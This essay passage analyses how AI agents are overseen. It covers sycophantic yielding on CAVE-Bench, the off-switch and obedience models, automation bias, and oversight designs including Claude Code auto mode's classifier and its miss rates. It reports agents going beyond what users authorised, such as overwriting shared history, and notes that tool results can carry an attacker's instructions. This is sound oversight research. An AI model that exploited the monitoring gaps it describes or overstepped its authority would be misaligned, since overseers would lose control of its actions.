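Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false by design, so the benchmark measures only the harm from yielding. An agent that refused every correction would get a perfect score on the harm measure. The written rule would probably do badly on true accusations of the same kind, because it accepts only evidence inside the workspace, and the decisive evidence in these tasks is outside it. The gates at least let the user insist on a correction.

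In the earlier illustration, suppose a gate cuts *z* by 74%, from 50% to 13%. For the agent that is right 80% of the time, the gate helps only if the agent still accepts at least 65% of valid objections, compared with 90% without the gate. A gate that blocked valid and invalid objections equally would shrink the benefit of the conversation from 6.8 points to 1.8. For the agent that is right 95% of the time, that same gate would help, cutting the loss from the conversation from 2.1 points to 0.5.

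The damage rates can also be used as values of *z*. With the other numbers unchanged, a model that yielded to false objections as often as Claude Sonnet 5 did would benefit from the manager as long as it was right less than 97.7% of the time. For a model that yielded as often as MiniMax M2.7 did, the limit would be 90%. Both limits are probably too low for everyday work, because an agent can often check an accusation there.

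The benchmark may count some actions as damage that a company would want. In one task, a compliance officer says that the company never authorised an external auditor's access. The agent's records contain a signed agreement, but the agent cannot access the official system. Every model in the study revoked the auditor's access, and the replay scored this as complete harm. A cautious employee might well have done the same, because leaving an unauthorised outsider in could be much worse than locking out a legitimate auditor for a day.

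### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether an agent should let a person overrule it at all, and treat this as a problem about information. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot shares the human's goal but is uncertain what *U* is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

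Suppose the sales agent is considering emailing its report to the board. There is an 80% chance that the email is worth 10 to the manager and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Sending it straight away has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the agent waits for approval, a perfectly rational manager will allow the email only when it is worth sending, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better because the manager knows whether the email is worth sending and the agent doesn't. In general, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

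The result changes when the human makes mistakes. The researchers assume that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, with

probability of allowing the action = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)).

A larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 10, the manager would allow the good email 73% of the time and the bad one 5%. Waiting would then be worth about 5.6, still more than acting. But if the agent were 98% sure that the email was good, acting would be worth 9.2 and waiting only 7.1, because most of the emails the manager blocked would be good ones.

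If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to *U*) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot).

The first term is the value of the human's judgment, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler's opinion carries almost no information, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

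Later work supports the role of uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models human error more generally and finds that deference depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is less than fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that excess uncertainty reduces the value a robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

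The robot in the game defers because the human's decision is informative. The game leaves out sycophancy, the problem that makes live conversation risky. A sycophantic model may defer because training rewarded agreement, in which case its deference is little evidence of whether the human knew better. The game is also about what the manager wants, so it gives much less reason to defer to the manager on factual questions such as why sales fell.

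### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives a series of orders. One robot always obeys. Another treats each order as a clue to what the human wants and acts on its estimate, even if that means disobeying. The paper defines the second robot's autonomy advantage as the extra value it produces over the first.

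"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the human wants and acts on that. It proves that the best possible robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the human never gives a mistaken order. The second robot can do better only by disobeying some orders. If the human is erratic, it can improve on their orders more in the long run, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

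These proofs assume that the robot has the right list of things the human might care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some items from the list in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. Similarly, if the sales agent believes that the manager cares only about accuracy and completeness, an order to leave out the online shop looks like a mistake, because the agent doesn't know that the company is selling the shop. Adding irrelevant items to the list made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm.

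Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys its first few orders regardless (ten in their simulation) and checks whether its own model of the human would have led it to do the same. If the model often recommends something else, it is probably missing something, so the robot should go on obeying. This check improved the performance of a robot with missing information and did not change that of a robot with complete information. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

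CAVE-Bench, where obedience causes the damage, addresses a different problem from the theorists', despite the apparent conflict. The theorists worry about an agent that misunderstands what people want, while the benchmark tests whether an agent abandons well-supported work over a factual claim. An agent could follow the manager's order to omit the shop and still ask for evidence of a currency error.

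### How well people check machines

Both theories depend on the human's judgment, and that judgment gets worse when a machine has already given an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. In the model at the start of this section, both errors lower *d*, the chance that a person objects to wrong work.

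In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were staged and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't apply to a working clinic. But if the sales manager caught only 20% of wrong reports, the conversation would slightly lower the accuracy of even the agent that is right 80% of the time.

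The *International AI Safety Report* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. The longer an agent works before anyone looks, the more effort a check requires. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they are worst at.

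Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces overreliance, although people tend to prefer designs that don't require this. Training may also help, but only partly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of 9.0% among the American public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets followed wrong advice less often but were no more willing to accept correct advice. A supervisor can therefore learn to object to more of an agent's mistakes without getting better at accepting its correct work.

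### People with AI against AI alone

If people corrected AI systems well, a person working with one should do better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In nearly all of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a manager reviews a finished report.

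The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One study found both effects with AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the combination reached 69%, below the AI alone.

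A person made the final decision in each case. On the bird task, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they overturned more right answers than wrong ones. The AI's accuracy doesn't determine whether a person should check its work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

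Most of those systems predate current language models. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But an update limited to generative AI suggests that the problem is not fading. For that update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

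Few experiments tested the AI by itself, so the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The results also varied widely, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. They found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. If that pattern is real, the manager might help most by choosing the quarters and leaving the calculation to the agent.

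Medicine has produced evidence on both sides. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest benefit from a similar model, and that other work suggests larger benefits when physicians receive training.

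The clearest counterexample is a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which the Max Planck Society describes in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups that combined people and AI systems were significantly more accurate than either alone, because the two make different errors that can cancel out. But pooling many opinions differs from letting one person overrule a machine. Errors cancel only if people form their own view, and a manager who reads the agent's report first may adopt its mistakes.

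### What accuracy leaves out

Even if people made an agent's work slightly worse on average, there would be reasons to keep them involved. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that full automation is sometimes ruled out on legal, ethical or safety grounds, and that an AI system may not share human values. Their comparisons also cover only performance on the measures the researchers chose, and a person may know that a measure is wrong.

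Some decisions also belong to the manager, even if the manager makes them badly. If the manager cancels the sales report because the board meeting has moved, the agent shouldn't weigh how likely this is to be a mistake. Under the model above, cancelling a correct report would count as damage, but the manager has the authority to cancel it, and an agent that resisted would be making a decision that isn't its own. The manager's authority doesn't extend to questions of fact, such as why sales fell.

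Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge. If the report misleads investors, the company needs someone who had the power to stop it and can explain why it went out. But this reason holds only if that person can follow the work well enough to intervene. A manager who approves reports without reading them can still take the blame, but investors are no better protected than if the agent had sent the report by itself.

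## Designs that keep oversight without constant dialogue

A manager can give an agent facts, corrections and commands to stop without staying in conversation with it. They can communicate only at a few chosen moments, such as before the work begins or just before an irreversible step. Software can also filter the messages between them. Both arrangements reduce social pressure, but they usually also reduce how much information gets through.

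### Agreeing on a plan first

An agent in plan mode waits for approval before it changes anything. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that extends this idea. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, asks the user a question if the request is unclear, then lists the steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list, ask for a new one or accept it, and nothing runs until they accept. If the plan stops working, the Orchestrator writes a new one, which also needs approval.

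When an agent shows a user its plan, the user can supply facts that the agent would never ask for. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, and the plan starts with a search on Amazon. The request isn't ambiguous, so the agent has no reason to ask a question. But a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger can change that step.

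The sales manager would benefit in the same way if the plan included the step "Add up sales from July to September", because the manager could see that the months were wrong. The mistake wouldn't be visible if the step were "Calculate third-quarter sales". A plan therefore helps only as far as it states the agent's assumptions.

It also can't reveal a gap that appears only during the work, such as two tables of returns that disagree. The agent can find some of these gaps by reading the files before it writes the plan. For gaps it finds later, Magentic-UI lets its agents ask the user during the task, but it instructs them to do their best without the user first. That works when a product is sold out or a website requires proof that the visitor is human, because the agents get stuck. An agent that adds up the wrong three months doesn't get stuck, so it has no reason to ask. Mozannar and colleagues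 arrived at this instruction by trying the system out, and they note that there is no clear signal for when an agent should interrupt someone.

Planning can stop a manager from repeating an argument after work begins, but not from putting it in the plan. A manager who believes the currency error is real can write "correct the currency error" into the plan, which makes it an approved step for the agent.

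Magentic-UI can also save a plan after a task so that the user can run it again. For a quarterly report, this would preserve the correction about fiscal quarters without another conversation. But a model writes the saved plan from the whole record of the task, including the user's messages, so the plan could preserve the currency theory too. Users can read and edit their saved plans, so they would have a chance to remove the theory.

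### Questions that wait for an answer

An agent that needs more information partway through a task can queue its question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, as in the model by Wang and colleagues. For example, a purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time can still collect suppliers' prices and calculate the total cost of each offer. The manager can reply when convenient and doesn't have to follow the work.

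A bolder design would let the agent continue on its best guess as long as it can undo every step. Suppose the sales agent has two hours of work that doesn't depend on the quarters and one hour that does, and the manager answers after three hours. If the agent waits for the answer, it finishes after four hours. If it guesses, it finishes after three hours when the guess is right and four when it is wrong. With a 40% chance of being wrong, it takes 3.4 hours on average. At worst, the agent wastes an hour of computing and finishes no later than if it had waited.

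This calculation fails if the agent emails the report before the answer arrives. It also assumes that the agent removes every trace of a wrong guess, including chart labels and sentences in the summary. A list of the steps that depend on the guess would help. The agent could also calculate monthly totals first and then combine them into either kind of quarter, so that only a few minutes of work depend on the answer.

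A queue fails when nobody looks at it or when it grows too long. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the rules its customer-service agents use to escalate cases when staff are scarce. This protects the staff, but whether a gap reaches a person could then depend on how busy the day is.

### A separate component that looks for gaps

A queue is useful only if the agent notices that it lacks something. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when prompted to check for ambiguity, but often answer it directly anyway. The gap widens when they are given retrieved documents. One remedy is to assign the check to a component that doesn't have to do the task.

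Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, using versions of the tasks that lacked important details. One agent read the code and edited it. A second, the Intent Agent, followed the record of the work and looked for missing information. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on applying the results to Codex, gives these success rates:

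| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Separate agent that looks for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete instructions | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the single agent recovered 41% of what the missing details had cost, and the pair recovered 94%.

The pair asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks, about three per task. The published rates imply that it solved 227 of those 344, while the agent that couldn't ask solved 153. On the other 156 tasks, the pair solved 120 and the other agent 121. Both lacked the missing details on those 156 tasks, so we would expect similar scores whether or not an answer would have helped. The similarity therefore doesn't support the article's conclusion that the system correctly recognised when it didn't need to ask. The overall result is better evidence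 that the pair missed little, since complete instructions led to only five more repairs.

The pair also asked its questions at more useful times. It asked 42% early in the work and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, after it had committed to an approach. A component that keeps checking can therefore catch gaps that no plan would have revealed, if someone is available to answer.

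The amount of that person's time this takes depends on the model. Across all tasks, Claude's pair asked an average of about two questions per task, while Kimi's asked between seven and eight and had the same success rate.

Edwards and Schuster's method may do less well elsewhere. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that it often misses necessary questions. CONTRA instead collects many possible questions and filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it achieved a better balance of precision and recall than the older method for all four agents tested on ClarifyCodeBench. The comparison comes from CONTRA's own developers, so someone else needs to repeat it.

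A second agent may not be necessary either. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a single model rate its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. With this prompt, models sought clarification more effectively on several benchmarks. Developers could also train an agent to ask, and could combine that training with either design.

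### Permission by consequence

Agents can recover missing facts through questions and plans. A harness can preserve people's ability to stop an agent by letting routine actions run and holding back irreversible ones.

In Magentic-UI, the developer labels each kind of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling down a page never is, so it runs immediately. Clicking a button could open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a model decides case by case whether to ask. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar filter that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built for Claude Code. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

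Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce interruptions. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions that Anthropic estimated for other companies' agents, a job of 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals.

A sandbox further reduces an agent's requests for approval by limiting which files and networks a program can reach. According to the AI Agent Index, Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, and it can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. Inside those limits, the agent can work without asking because the damage can't spread far.

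None of this protects the manager from a bad report. If an agent deletes a correct currency conversion from a spreadsheet, no prompt appears, because the deletion is reversible. But the manager can undo it only after learning about it. The harm becomes irreversible when the manager acts on the report, and the harness can't control that.

### Why people approve almost everything

Asking permission for every action may provide less oversight than it appears to. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may read plans more attentively, or they may just want a different plan more often than they want to refuse a command.

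Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

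The habit is easy to understand. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes ten seconds, the user has to read for almost three hours, on average, to find a dangerous one. Each safe command also gives them a little more reason to expect that the next will be safe.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

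The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Even if real users caught twice as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly three-quarters.

### How auto mode decides

In Anthropic's auto mode, a model instead of the user decides whether to approve an agent's actions. In August 2026, auto mode replaced permission requests before each action as the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

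Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the harness decides which actions to allow. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so the harness allows both. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because people can review them later in the project's version history. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. A quick first check allows or flags each action, leaning towards flagging. A second check reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it.

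When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is connected, the harness ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block, and removed tool results because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier did worse in tests with this extra text. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

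| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions let through (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data let through (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" here means that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The second check removes most of the false alarms but also misses more dangerous actions. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 real cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

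In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier failed to block a dangerous action, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had approved. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never agreed to.

In the study with testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. They refused only six that auto mode allowed, so also requiring a person to approve every action would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. This is little evidence of how a careful expert would perform, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

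Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% in auto mode. The people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much less favourable result, an 81% miss rate in 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, partly because risky changes got through as ordinary file edits.

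Auto mode can act faster than a person watching the screen. The classifier now also receives the state of the project before a command that could discard uncommitted work, which might have prevented the agent from deleting the developer's work. But the classifier can't supply a missing fact or detect a wrong explanation. An edit to the sales figures inside the project folder doesn't reach the classifier, and if it did, the manager's demand to fix the currency error would look like consent.

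### Taking the pressure out of a message

A filter can also reword the manager's messages. When AISI tested turning users' statements into questions, sycophancy fell most when a separate model, rather than the one answering, did the rewording.

If the manager insisted that a currency error caused the fall, the separate model could leave out the insistence and pass on to the agent only the question of whether it did.

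If the filter also reworded orders as questions, it would hand the manager's decisions to the agent. For example, "Leave out the online shop" would become "Should the report leave out the online shop?" A command to stop also has to reach the agent unchanged and at once. The filter would therefore have to distinguish decisions from claims about the world, and the agent couldn't tell if the filter got one wrong. The filter would also have to keep any reasons the manager gives. "I'm sure, because the bank changed the rate on 3 October" contains a date that the agent can check.

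AISI tested rewording only on single artificial messages, so its results don't show how well it would work on a long job.

Another approach leaves the message unchanged but limits its effect. For example, Mao and colleagues used CAVE-Bench to test a gate that requires new evidence or a second confirmation before an irreversible step. The second confirmation is the gate's weak point. A manager who is right but can't show the agent why needs that option, but it also lets a stubborn manager push a mistake through by asking twice.

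### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules on when their models should ask, assume or stop. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Anthropic also says Claude is annoying when it asks more questions than necessary on simple agent tasks. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked.

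Anthropic also says that Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or not starting. This makes sense for objections to the task itself, but it would be a poor reason to keep quiet about a gap that the agent couldn't have found earlier, such as the two conflicting tables.

OpenAI puts more weight on the agent's own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's published rules for how models should behave, tells the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to the value-of-information rule.

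*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay on an earlier 2025 version of the Spec, lists stating assumptions and asking questions as a guideline, the Spec's lowest level of authority. The rule against sycophancy is one level higher.

Under either company's rules, the agent would probably choose the likelier quarters if the sales report were an internal draft, and ask if it were going straight to investors. Neither company says how likely or how serious a mistake has to be before the agent should ask, so the model has to judge that itself, and the experiments on clarifying questions show that models often judge it badly.

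Stating assumptions deserves more attention than its low rank suggests, because it works even when nobody is there. If the report opens with "This covers July to September, on the assumption that you meant calendar quarters", the manager can spot the mistake in seconds on Monday morning. The weekend is still lost, though, and the method fails if the agent doesn't notice it is making an assumption.

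### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

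The obligation was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review says these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date applies to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, take effect in 2028.

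An agent that writes an internal sales report would normally fall outside these categories, but one that screens job applicants would fall inside. Article 14 doesn't require such an agent to hold a conversation or get approval for every action. It could work through applications overnight if someone who understands its limits can stop it and reverse its decisions. A permission prompt would give that person the formal power to intervene, but if they approve nearly everything out of habit, it is doubtful that their oversight is effective as the law intends.

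### Which messages each design keeps

In this table, the manager has no other contact with the agent after the first instruction. The last two rows are exceptions, where the channel between them stays open but the design changes what passes through it or what it can achieve. Every design except rewording leaves any pressure in the first instruction in place.

| Design | Missing facts | Corrections | Commands to stop | Later social pressure |
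|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed plan | Keeps those that come up before the work | Keeps changes to the plan, drops later ones | Keeps them until the plan is accepted | Drops it |
| Queued questions | Keeps answers to what the agent asks | Drops most | Drops them without a separate stop control | Keeps any that comes with an answer |
| Separate agent that looks for gaps | Keeps more, including gaps found during the work | Drops most | Drops them without a separate stop control | Keeps any that comes with an answer |
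| Approval of every action | Drops most | Keeps refusals of single actions | Keeps them, but habit weakens them | Drops most |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Drops most | Keeps refusals of those actions | Keeps them for those actions | Drops most |
| Auto mode | Drops them | Drops them | Replaces most with a model's decision | Drops it |
| Rewording claims as questions | Keeps them if the rewording is accurate | Keeps them as claims to check | Keeps them only if they bypass the rewording | Drops most |
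| Evidence before undoing work | Keeps them | Keeps those with evidence or a second confirmation | Keeps them | Keeps it, but limits its effect |
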